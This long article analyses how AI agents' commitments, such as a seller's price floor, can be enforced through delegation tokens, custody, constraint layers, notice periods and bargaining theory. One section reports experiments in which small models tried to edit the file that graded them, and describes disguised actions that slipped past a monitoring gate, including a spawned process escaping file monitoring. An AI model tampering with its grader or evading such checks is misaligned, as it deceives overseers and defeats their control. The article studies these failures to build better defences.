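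A price floor applies to each sale separately, so it holds however many delegates there are. A limit on a total is harder to pass on to delegates. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each also limited to one item. Both keep within their limits, and the principal ends up with two items. To prevent this, the delegates need a shared record in which each reserves a purchase before making it, and checking the limit and reserving the purchase must happen as a single step.

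Retries can break the same limit. A purchase that times out may still have gone through, and a second attempt would then buy a second item. Ordinary software gives both attempts the same identifier so that the shop can recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang note that a language-model agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching tools, so that the second attempt no longer matches the first. The lender who was promised a minimum balance would want one shared record of what is left to spend that accounts for purchases whose outcome is still unknown.

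Conditions can also disappear when one system translates them for another. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the mail service receives a general permission to send mail. A price floor could disappear the same way if a marketplace lets an owner authorize an agent to sell but has no field for a minimum price.

### Signed chains of delegation

South and colleagues mainly want to show whom an agent acts for. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. Their scheme uses three signed records. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. Any service that trusts the identity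 provider can check the records.

The limits can pass from agent to agent. Suppose a project-management agent asks an accounting agent at another company for some figures, and describes in plain English what it may see. The accounting agent replies with a structured version of the description, such as read-only access to two columns of a named dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This is more flexible than a macaroon but less secure, because a mistake in the translation can widen the permission and the reviewer may miss it. South and colleagues also warn that when another party has to enforce the limits, its reliability becomes a critical point of failure.

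A chain of signatures can show that the seller gave an agent some authority, but not that the seller gave no other agent more. The seller can sign one token that permits sales at 80 or above and another that permits sales at any price, and the buyer may see only the first. Similarly, withdrawing the permission the buyer knows about may not end an agent's access. In VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang review, an agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains.

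Signed delegation is more useful after a breach. Suppose the seller promised an earlier customer that nobody else would pay less than 80, and the second agent then sells at 50 using a token the seller signed. The token is good evidence that the seller authorised the sale, and the customer can use it to claim damages or a deposit. The same applies when a copy or successor makes the sale, if the marketplace requires tokens, but a sale the owner arranges by phone may have no token.

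### Requiring delegates to run the same layer

The seller could instead give the layer an inheritance clause that blocks the agent from hiring any agent that can't produce an attestation of an identical layer. The delegate's layer contains the same clause, so the requirement extends to the delegate's own delegates. The check takes little computation, since the layer only verifies a signature and compares two hashes. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock governs one agent at a time, so such a clause would be an addition to it.

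An exact comparison will reject many good subcontractors. A broker may run a version with one extra line of code for its own records, or may refuse to install its clients' software. The layer could accept a list of approved versions, but then someone has to maintain the list, and the buyer has to trust that person.

The clause also applies only when the layer can detect that the agent is delegating. The agent could hand over the sale by emailing a colleague "Could you find a home for this by Friday?", which mentions no price and calls no function. The designer can require the agent to delegate through a structured request, but an agent that can still send free text to people with their own accounts can bypass this requirement.

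The clause binds only the agent that the seller hired. Even if that agent runs the right layer, the subcontractor's company has other agents, other copies of its software, and an owner who can make phone calls, so all four cases can arise again there.

### Holding the thing itself

With custody, the layer doesn't need to track the agents. The registry's signature requirement for the domain name applies to the subcontractor, the copy, the successor and the owner, because none of them has the layer's key. Some systems for AI agents already work similarly. In SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the user approves an exact description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the passwords carries out only the operation that matches.

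The four remedies reach different people:

| Remedy | Subcontractor | Copy without the layer | Successor | Principal in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking permissions | Bound by the credential it receives | Bound only if it has no wider credential | Bound only if it has no wider credential | Bound only if the issuer kept back any wider credential |
| Signed delegation | Traceable to the principal | Traceable if it has to show a token | Traceable if it has to show a token | Not covered |
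| Inheritance clause | Bound if hired through the layer | Not bound | Bound only if the bound agent appoints it | Not bound |
| Custody | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |

Custody works only if breaking the promise requires something that the layer alone controls. Money is suitable because a bank or blockchain prevents anyone from spending the same unit twice. A signing key is suitable if the layer generated it, since otherwise someone may have kept a copy. A document is suitable if the original matters, as with some title deeds, or if nobody else has seen the contents. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access to information can't take it back from someone who has already received it.

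Promises of effort are harder to enforce. Suppose a buying agent promises to search thoroughly for the cheapest supplier. The layer can hold a computing budget and release it only for that search. This guarantees that the agent spends the budget but not that it searches well, since it might run the same query over and over.

Breaking a promise about speech requires no scarce resource. If the seller promises never to disparage the buyer, the insult can still come from another agent, a copy or an employee using a different account. A layer that holds the password to the seller's official account can keep the insult from appearing there, which is useful if readers would believe it only from that account. For a promise about general conduct, such as treating suppliers fairly, it isn't clear what the layer would hold.

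South and colleagues draw much the same distinction between limits on resources and limits on tasks. Ordinary software can make a folder read-only because folders are separate and can be listed, but open-ended tasks are harder to break down into a list of operations. South and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits on resources and treating limits on tasks, written in ordinary language, as guidance. Their advice is for users who want to restrain their own agents, but a counterparty has even more reason to follow it, because the agent's principal may want the limit to fail.

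A deposit can turn a promise about effort or speech into one about money, which the layer can hold. Someone then has to decide whether the principal broke the promise, which is often the hard part.

### Agents that build their own successors

When a promise concerns something no layer can control, the counterparty may have to depend on the agent to build successors that keep the promise. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied whether an agent that reasons by formal proof could do this. They modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others like themselves, repeating the design like tiles on a floor.

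Suppose a seller's agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action won't lead to a sale below 80. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same system. It can't check the successor's decisions one by one, because it doesn't know which offers will arrive or what a more capable agent would do about them. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. For every statement φ, it would have to prove in T that

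if T proves φ, then φ.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, T can prove this sentence only for statements φ that T already proves. If T proved the sentence for every φ, it would prove everything, including that 1 equals 2, so a consistent agent can't approve the successor in this way. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that if trusting a reasoner means formally proving that its conclusions will be true, an agent can trust only strictly weaker reasoners. Each generation would then have to reason in a weaker system than the one before, but people usually want new models to be more capable.

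A constraint layer avoids part of this problem, because the proof that it blocks every acceptance below 80 doesn't depend on the successor's reasoning being sound. The agent would still have to trust the successor not to bypass the layer or build something that bypasses it, so the Löbian obstacle remains for everything the layer doesn't control.

The obstacle also depends on requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier stages trust its later ones in this sense.

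By that standard, a price floor doesn't tile in an ordinary bargainer, because the agent gains 20 by deleting the floor when the final offer of 60 arrives. Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. Such an agent would refuse 60 if it thought buyers could predict its refusals and would offer more because of them. Intuitively, it shouldn't need a layer to keep its commitments.

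Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. For any plan that involves modifying itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

Another theorem covers an agent that decides separately in each situation without knowing its later choices. This theorem requires much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one situation, and the agent must know how good its best later action will be without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches and say that such theorems are far from giving practical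 advice.

Even if the assumptions held, the results would give a buyer only limited reassurance. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to remove its floor may be indifferent, and so might remove it anyway. The theorems also assume that outcomes depend on how an agent behaves and not on how it is built. Attestation seems to break this assumption, because a buyer may offer 80 to a seller with a proven layer and 40 to one who would refuse just as firmly but can't show it. The second seller then has a good reason to modify itself by installing a layer.

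### Binding a network instead of a rule

A commenter on Leskelä's post proposed a different way to deal with successors. The commenter used to think that verifying a neural network had little practical use, because the agent could modify itself or build a successor. The commenter now believes that verification can be enough in some situations, if the agent commits in advance to using the verified network, for instance through a blockchain.

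The registry would transfer the domain name only with evidence that one particular network, identified by its hash, had approved the transfer. A successor has a different hash and the owner has none, so neither could make a transfer alone. A copy would do no harm as long as it had the same instructions and information, since it would decide the same way. The registry checks which network approved the transfer, but the rule for approving it stays inside the network, so the promise could be much subtler than a price floor.

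The buyer would first have to verify the network, by methods that may never be developed. The registry would also need evidence that the approval really came from that network. An attestation could provide this evidence, but the registry would have to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof would take minutes for each pass through a large network, and a language model needs many passes to write even a short answer.

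The mechanism also has to fix the network's instructions and control its sources of information. The same network might refuse an offer of 60 under its published instructions but accept 50 if it receives a private note to clear the stock by Friday.

The commenter claims only that this works in some situations, and they seem to be much the same ones where custody works. A blockchain can require the network's approval before it releases money, but it can't require approval for a phone call or a press release. Binding the network allows a more complicated rule, but only about things the mechanism already controls.

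This makes the idea more attractive for an insurance fund than for a price floor, which a short program can already enforce. The fund's money can be held in custody, but "pay every fair claim" is too vague for a short program. Policyholders could test one fixed network on thousands of past claims before they joined. The contract would then pay every claim that network approved, even if the insurer later trained another that approved fewer.

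## Who can change or remove the layer?

A registry that accepts only the layer's signature binds the seller, its other agents and their successors, but only while the registry keeps that requirement and the layer keeps its rule. To check that the commitment will last, the buyer has to find out who can change either one. A seller may advertise the floor as "hard-coded", meaning that the number 80 is in the program itself rather than in a settings file. A developer can still change it by releasing a new version.

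### The people with power over a layer

For the domain name, at least seven parties could interfere with the floor:

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Issue a version with a lower floor, which takes effect if the layer installs updates automatically |
| Principal | Stop running the layer, or withdraw the name from sale |
| Host | Shut the layer down, or load a different program in its place |
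| Hardware maker | Cancel the certificate behind the attestation, or sign a false attestation |
| Holders of upgrade keys | Replace the rule with a signed instruction |
| Registry | Accept a different signature |
| Court | Order any of the others to act |

Some of these powers do not harm the promise. If the host shuts the layer down, nobody can sign a transfer, so the seller loses sales but the floor holds. A shutdown can, however, break a promise to act. If the layer is due to refund the buyer's 80 on day 31 and the host shuts it down on day 30, the buyer gets no refund.

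A shutdown can also be the first step in removing a floor. If the registry replaces lost keys on request, the seller can delete the layer, report its key as lost and register a new key that no floor controls.

Courts are the hardest to exclude. Users of smart contracts sometimes agree to accept whatever the code does and not to sue. These agreements make lawsuits more costly and less likely, but probably can't rule them out. A judge may be unable to change the code, but can still order whoever profited to pay the money back.

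### Limiting the power to make changes

A developer can write the layer without any function for changing the rule. On a blockchain, a smart contract's code normally can't change unless it provides for changes itself, so a buyer can read the code to check whether the rule can be changed. The buyer also has to check any other programs the code relies on. If the contract gets the minimum price from a second contract, whoever controls the second contract controls that price. On an ordinary server, leaving out the function gives less protection, because the host can load another program. That program couldn't open the layer's sealed key, but the registry might accept a new key.

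Another approach is to require several keyholders, such as three of five, to sign any change. This protects against one stolen key or one person's change of mind. It gives no protection if the seller secretly controls three of the keys, and little if the keyholders are its employees.

Destroying the upgrade key would stop everyone from using it, but the seller can't easily prove that it kept no copy. A smart contract can instead delete its record of who may change it, and anyone can check that the record is gone.

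The designer can also require the counterparty's consent to change or remove the layer. This suits the promise not to sell elsewhere before Friday, but not a price floor, which the buyer would gladly waive. If the seller has promised an earlier customer that nobody else will pay less than 80, it would be better to require that customer's consent.

### How much notice is enough?

With a public delay, people can change the layer only after a notice period. Suppose changes need 7 days' notice, and the layer holds the buyer's payment of 80 until the item arrives. The buyer checks that no change is pending and then pays. If delivery takes 3 days, the deal is over at least 4 days before any new change can take effect.

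If delivery takes 30 days, the seller can announce on the first day that the layer will release payments on request. The seller can then collect the 80 on day 7 and never deliver. The buyer has no protection for the last 23 days.

The buyer must check for pending changes before paying. If the seller announced a change five days before the payment, only two days of protection remain, too few even for the 3-day deal.

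A short notice period can still protect a long deal if the buyer can take its money back during those 7 days. Software can check for announcements every hour, so the buyer is unlikely to miss one. But a refund won't compensate a buyer who has already spent money expecting the deal to go through, for instance on packaging printed with the domain name. It would be safer to apply each change only to deals that begin after it takes effect, which protects deals of any length but leaves any fault in the current deals unrepaired.

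With a price floor, the buyer wants the change to happen, so the notice period has to be longer than the buyer is willing to wait. Suppose the buyer expects the seller to give in and leaves a final offer of 41 open for eight days. The buyer would gain 59 next week instead of 20 today, so it waits unless the delay costs it more than 39. Seven days' notice is long enough for a ticket to Saturday's concert, but probably not for a domain name that the buyer will use for ten years.

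### When the keyholders agree to lift the floor

Suppose the floor can be removed only if the seller and an independent guardian both sign. The buyer makes a final offer of 60. The seller would gain 20 from a sale at that price, so it offers the guardian 5 to sign and keeps 15, which leaves both better off. A buyer who foresees this can offer a little more than 40, even though removing the floor requires both signatures.

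Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied this problem for a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm signs a contract with its workers that commits it to high production if the competitor enters, which would make entry unprofitable. Once the competitor has entered, however, the firm and its workers can both gain by agreeing to produce less. If everyone has the same information, the competitor expects them to do this and enters anyway.

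Dewatripont found that private information can preserve some of the commitment. For the price floor, suppose the guardian earns a commission on the recorded price and can't see the offers. When the seller reports a final offer of 60, the guardian doesn't know whether that is true or the buyer is secretly paying another 20. A guardian who is suspicious enough will refuse to sign, so the floor stays in place even when the report is true.

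*Commitment without Reputation* studies the same question in games where one side moves and the other responds, as when a buyer makes an offer and a seller answers it. It finds that if the contract is visible, the responder gets the best result available from any strategy that the contracting parties wouldn't later agree to change. The seller can therefore still gain from a floor that the guardian could help remove, but only if the two of them would choose to keep it.

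Contracts are especially vulnerable to renegotiation. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* points out that firms can quickly cancel a contract when all its parties gain, whereas an investment in a factory is harder to undo. A rule that nobody can change is more like the factory. Requiring a notice period before changes take effect also helps, because agreeing to lift a price floor next week can't save a sale if the buyer's offer expires tomorrow.

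### The DAO

Even if a contract's code gives nobody the power to change it, the people who run the blockchain can override it together. This happened in 2016 to The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and whose promoters had presented its code as final.

On 17 June, Buterin (2016), one of Ethereum's founders, announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that an attacker was draining the fund. The contract had a "split" function that let investors move their share into a new fund. The attacker called this function again before the first call had finished, and so collected the same money many times in one transaction. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ethereum Blockchain Forks to Return Stolen Funds*, the attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million.

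The Ethereum system itself worked correctly throughout. The code also kept the attacker from withdrawing the money from the new fund for at least 27 days, which gave everyone else time to react.

The developers proposed a hard fork, a change to the software that splits the blockchain in two if some users refuse it. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single entity, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make the decision. The developers therefore used a public vote to choose the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. Users could still choose the other option.

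The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's fund and related accounts into a recovery contract, and that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who add new blocks to the chain, went along with it. Detrio (2017) notes in *EIP-779*, the official record, that the fork transferred the balances without changing Ethereum's rules. Investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether, and a trustee could withdraw the remainder.

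About 15 per cent of miners stayed on the original chain, where the fork had no effect. At first, no major exchange traded that chain's coins. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) said in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would put its resources into the new chain. The original chain survived as Ethereum Classic.

A buyer and seller with 60 at stake needn't worry much about a fork. This one followed a theft of about $50 million and a month of argument, and it needed the cooperation of most miners. Nobody would do all that over one domain name. The risk is greater for a contract that holds a noticeable share of all the money on its blockchain. On the day of the attack, Buterin had advised developers to keep most contracts below about $10 million until they had more experience preventing bugs. His exceptions included systems that a community could easily fork and whose value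 depended on agreement outside Ethereum.

### Separating what an agent learns from what it may do

A learning agent may also change the layer by finding a way to widen its own permissions. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a design meant to prevent this. The agent's operator writes a document that sets out the agent's task, its forbidden actions and the limits of its authority. The system computes the document's hash every time it starts, and anyone can compare the result with the published hash. The agent's weights, memory and skills are not in the document, so they can change without affecting the hash.

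A fixed gate checks every action against the document, and the agent can't write to either. A change that only tightens limits needs no signature, but one that loosens any limit requires the operator's signature and changes the hash.

The gate evaluates actions by their effects. If an agent edits a test file and labels the edit "update value", the gate still treats it as tampering with the test. The gate is also supposed to catch harmful combinations, such as reading a secret and then sending it in a message.

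Qin and colleagues prove that

P(any executed action exceeds the limits) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash.

Here δ_A is the chance that the gate misjudges an effect at some point during the run, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash is the chance that someone substitutes another document without being detected. No term depends on what the agent has learned. Like Rhodes and Kang's bound, this one holds only if its assumptions do, and Qin and colleagues say they haven't built a reliable gate for unrestricted actions such as arbitrary shell commands.

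They tested the gate on software repair tasks with two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. When the agents kept getting reports that their code was still failing, they tried to edit the file that graded them in 27 per cent of runs with Mistral and 31 per cent with Qwen. Each model tried this in all 12 runs of its worst task. Without the gate, these edits went through, although none produced a passing result. The gate blocked all of them. With the gate, Qwen found a proper repair for one task in all 12 runs, up from 9 without it, but neither model ever found one for the worst tasks.

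Qin and colleagues also attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions, using eight disguises for each of four forbidden effects:

| What the gate checks | Attacks it let through |
|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 24 of 32 |
| Forbidden words in the action | 16 of 32 |
| The file that the action names | 8 of 32 |
| The file that the program actually opens | 0 of 32 |

The last version performed best because it monitors which files are opened, and some programs name a harmless file and then open a forbidden one. But it monitors only files opened within the agent's own process, so a second program started by the agent could escape it. The same researchers wrote the attacks and the gate, so the zero result is weak evidence about attackers with more time and other ideas.

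Another experiment tested whether refusals teach agents to propose fewer forbidden actions. The rate of forbidden proposals fell for all three models tested (from 34 per cent to zero for Mistral), but there were only seven new tasks and none of the differences was statistically significant. The rate fell as much or more when the reasons for the refusals were scrambled, so the models had apparently become more cautious in general without learning the specific rule. This doesn't weaken the gate's guarantee, which doesn't depend on the models learning.

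A buyer may not be able to detect a replaced network by questioning it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answers to all 24 multiple-choice questions about permitted behaviour, so a seller could have swapped one for the other without the buyer noticing. The questions were easy enough that both models answered them all correctly, and harder ones might distinguish the two, but Qin and colleagues conclude that the signed document should be used to establish a network's identity.

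The design's main weakness as a commitment is that the operator holds the signing key. The design prevents the seller's agent from lowering the floor to 60, but the seller can still sign that change. A buyer would see the change from the new hash but have no reason to object to a lower floor. To bind the seller, the registry would have to accept only the original hash, or changes would need a notice period or someone else's signature.

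A party that can freely tighten the layer's constraints can also break a promise. A seller could raise the price floor from 80 to 95 after the buyer, relying on the lower figure, had paid for an inspection. An agent could lose permission to pay a promised refund. A commitment would therefore need protection against both tightening and loosening, at least where the counterparty relies on the agent to act.

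### Repairing faults without reopening the promise

The case for removing every override is that people who regret a promise can use an override meant for faults to escape it. Whoever holds the override decides what counts as a fault, so a seller who has made a final offer of 60 may call the price floor faulty in order to accept less.

Such an override weakens the promise but doesn't necessarily destroy it. The buyer can treat the chance of misuse like the chance that a second signing key exists, and still respect the floor if that chance is low enough. For a higher floor, the chance must be lower, so a seller who wants one has to give up more of its power to make repairs.

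But faults do happen. A programmer might record prices in cents and forget to convert the floor, so that the layer permits any sale above 0.80. Another mistake could make the layer reject every offer. If this mistake has a 2 per cent chance of occurring and nobody can repair it, the seller loses an average of 0.80 of the 40 that the floor is worth to it, which seems acceptable for one sale. The loss could be far larger for a layer that holds millions for years, and in The DAO's case most miners preferred to break the commitment in the code rather than let the loss stand.

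A designer can reduce the conflict by separating the power to stop the layer from the power to change it. The seller of the domain name can safely have a stop button that blocks all transfers, because pressing it can't produce a sale at 60. When the layer holds a buyer's payment, stopping it should return the money if the item hasn't been delivered. An outside reviewer can have the power to repair the layer, provided that repairs are publicly announced and don't affect deals already under way. Under this arrangement, some faults will do damage before anyone can fix them.

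### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some principals may not be free to give up every override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* entry gives as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

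These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

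An agent that sells domain names would probably not count as high-risk, so its price floor could stay irrevocable. A hiring system is more likely to cause a conflict. Suppose an employer promises a professional body that its system will reject every applicant without a licence, and installs a layer that nobody can overrule. If the system misreads a valid licence as expired, then under Article 14 a member of the employer's staff should probably be able to reverse the rejection, which would give the override to the party the professional body wanted to bind.

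A layer that stops the system from rejecting anyone without a person's approval would raise no such problem, because it restricts the AI and leaves the decision to the staff. The employer could also leave the licence rule to the professional body, which would confirm each applicant's licence before they could start work. Staff could then overrule the AI but not waive the licence requirement. Regulators might accept this, since employees already work under outside rules they can't waive, but it's unclear under the Act whether such a rule would count as part of the AI system.

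## What does a fixed rule cost in situations nobody foresaw?

A price floor that nobody can lift stays in force even when lifting it would help both sides. In the example so far, both sides knew that the item was worth 100 to the buyer, so a floor of 80 blocked no sale as long as the buyer believed it was binding. A real seller usually has to set the floor before finding out what the buyer can pay.

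### A floor set before the buyer arrives

Suppose 80 per cent of buyers value the item at 100 and the other 20 per cent value it at 70. The seller still values it at 40 and can't tell the buyers apart. Every buyer is certain that the floor binds.

| Average per buyer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 80 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 48 |
| Floor of 70 | 30 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 54 |

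The seller earns more with the higher floor, although it destroys an average of 6 in joint gain, because it blocks one sale in five and each of those sales would have produced 30. (A floor of 95 would earn the seller 44, but is harder to make credible.)

A floor of 80 earns more than a floor of 70 only if more than 75 per cent of buyers have the high value, so the seller has to estimate that share to choose between them. If the true share is 60 per cent, the floor of 80 earns 24 per buyer instead of the 30 that a floor of 70 would earn, and a seller who has made the floor irrevocable can't correct the mistake.

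### Exceptions to the floor

The seller could add a clause that lowers the floor to 70 for any buyer who proves a low value, for example by showing a competitor's signed offer to sell the same thing at 70. The seller then loses no sales and earns 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38.

A high-value buyer who obtains the exception with a forged offer saves 10. If a fraction f of high-value buyers do this, the seller earns 38 − 8f, which is more than the 32 it earns with the rigid floor when f is below 0.75. Even if all of them cheat, the seller earns 30, the same as with a floor of 70 for everyone.

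That margin will shrink if forgery is easy, because every high-value buyer gains from forging and f will rise. The seller's policy also has little incentive to check the proof, because a sale at 70 earns 30 and a refusal earns nothing. The layer should therefore check the competitor's signature itself. It could also hold a deposit from anyone who claims the exception. If the check catches one forgery in four and a caught forger can still buy at 80, any deposit above 30 makes forgery unprofitable.

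*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) studies this trade-off for a government that appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than the government itself. The government can still overrule the banker, but it suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary times, that loss outweighs the benefit of overruling. In a severe crisis, the government would overrule a banker who held firm, so the banker gives way just enough to prevent it.

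A price floor could have a similar escape clause, which lets the seller lift the floor by paying 40 to a charity. If the item is worth 40 to the seller, they profit from lifting the floor only at a price above 80, so the floor is as strong as before. But if the item is a concert ticket that the seller can no longer use, it is worth nothing to them, and they profit at any price above 40. The clause still doesn't help a buyer who values the item at 70 when it is worth 40 to the seller, because the seller would gain at most 30 from the sale, which is less than the fee.

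In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who want to save but expect to be tempted to spend. These savers learn only later how much they need the money, and no rule can depend on that need because nobody else can verify it. The best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, and under certain conditions it consists of nothing else. This is encouraging for simple floors, but the result doesn't carry over directly to bargaining because a saver has no opponent.

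In the seller's case, a lottery does better than a plain floor without any proof. The layer accepts every offer of 80 and accepts offers of 70 with a probability just under 2/3. A high-value buyer offers 80, because that gains it 20 for certain, while offering 70 gains it slightly less than 20 on average. Low-value buyers offer 70 and often get the item. The seller earns almost 36, so the exception with proof is better only if f is below about 0.25. The lottery works only if a refused buyer can't try again and the seller can't influence the draw.

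### When two fixed rules collide

A floor of 80 and a buyer's cap of 60 permit no sale. Suppose each side decides whether to install its rule without seeing what the other has done, and they trade at 70 if neither has a rule. The gains are:

| | Buyer has no rule | Buyer has a cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has no rule** | Seller 30, buyer 30 | Seller 20, buyer 40 |
| **Seller has a floor of 80** | Seller 40, buyer 20 | Both 0 |

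Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each installs its rule a third of the time. The rules therefore conflict in one deal out of nine, and the two sides together lose an average of 6.67 per deal out of the 60 they could have shared.

Each side would rather commit first. If the buyer sees the floor before choosing, it does best to set no cap and pay 80. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this advantage can lead agents to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. His warning concerns consequentialists, who choose by future results and don't care whether someone's past malice produced their present options. Such a buyer pays 80 and doesn't hold the early commitment against the seller. If the buyer instead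 refused on principle to reward early commitment, the seller would have no reason to race.

Racing to commit first also makes each mistake more likely, because an agent that commits earlier knows less. The seller may fix its floor before learning how many buyers have the high value, or before the buyer's evidence of a cap arrives. An agent could wait to see whether the other side already has a rule, but it would lose the race to an agent that doesn't wait.

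*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed, so that neither can influence the other's choice. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

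### Safe Pareto improvements

The buyer and seller could avoid the collision by agreeing beforehand to trade at 70. But if the seller thinks the buyer will back down, it expects to gain 40 and won't settle for 30. The buyer may be just as confident, and each has a reason to claim confidence even if it has none.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to the game that leaves nobody worse off, however the players would have played the original, so they don't have to agree on who would have backed down. In the original version of the proposal, principals send representatives to play for them and agree to change the representatives' goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that each side would then need to see how the other's representative makes decisions.

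They suggest a token game instead. Each side announces a token, a choice that has no effect by itself, and both have committed in advance to particular real actions for each pair of tokens. Anyone can check afterwards whether they took those actions. This suits constraint layers because a layer can carry out the actions without evidence about how the policy chose its token.

An example comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede. It never does, because swerving always gives it more, but conceding to a player who dares or swerves raises the total payoff to 8. The players commit to use that outcome, with side payments, to improve the others:

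| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. The players' incentives keep the same proportions, so they should choose as they did before, and no outcome is worse for either of them than before. The crash still has to hurt, because if it became harmless, daring would be more attractive, and a player who had expected the other to swerve could end up worse off.

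The argument assumes that players ignore any action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are reasonable for a careful reasoner, but a language model might well choose differently when the actions are renamed or the stakes are smaller.

Side payments alone can't improve the game between the floor and the cap. The total gain is already 60 in every outcome except the collision, so in those outcomes one side's gain can rise only if the other's falls. Each side's gains of 20, 30 and 40 must therefore stay the same, and any formula mv + b that leaves them unchanged also leaves the collision's 0 unchanged.

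For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose using an outside bettor. Before they play, the buyer and seller sell a security and commit that if their rules collide, they will still trade but pay the whole gain of 60 to whoever holds it. A bettor who expects a collision in one deal out of nine would pay up to 6.67 for the security, which gives each side 3.33. Their average total is then 60, as if collisions never happened, but a collision is still just as unattractive compared with the other outcomes.

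This works only if the bettor does not influence the play, the players learn nothing about each other from the price, and the players make no other commitments before selling the security. The last condition is a serious obstacle to using the scheme in a commitment race, because a seller that has already installed its floor has violated that condition.

The players also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made token-game improvements much more common but tended to make bargaining over them harder, because payments can also move gains from one player to the other.

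*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method for programs that can read each other. Each program keeps its usual demand, but if the demands are incompatible and both programs have a renegotiation clause, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. With the floor and the cap, for example, the result could be a sale at 70. This is an improvement for any given pair of demands, but a buyer who expects incompatible demands to lead to a sale at 70 has less reason to avoid them.

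### When the shield's model is wrong

A rule can also fail because its designers misunderstood the environment. Leskelä notes that automated parts of nuclear deterrence have nearly caused mistaken launches because of unforeseen details such as unusual weather. Shields, which use a model to work out which actions are safe, depend even more on their designers' assumptions than a price check does.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke a shield's assumption about a simulated mine. A pump in the mine must run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, since pumping could cause an explosion. The original shield assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict and the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

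When the system detects a violation of its assumptions, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. It then checks whether a shield can still enforce every rule. If not, it weakens the rules as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, the new rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

| | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
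|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Network with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Network with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed program written for the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

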